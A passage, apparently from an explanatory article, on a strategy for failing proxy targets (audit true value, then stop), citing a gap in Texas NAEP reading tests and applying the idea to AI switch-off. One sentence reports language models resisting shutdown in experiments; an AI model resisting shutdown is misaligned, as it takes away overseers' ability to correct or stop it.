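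This strategy depends on knowing which way true value is moving. An audit can help, but there was no NAEP test of fourth-grade reading in Texas between 1994 and 1998, so teaching might have got worse for several years before anyone could tell. The strategy also depends on being able to stop. Neth finds it plausible for public policy, but notes that governments may have legal or institutional reasons to keep pursuing a failing target. He also finds it plausible for AI, if systems will let people switch them off. Some language models have resisted shutdown in experiments, although it's unclear how much of this was role-play. Neth thinks it's probably easier to make sure people can switch an AI system off than to find the best proxy for every situation.
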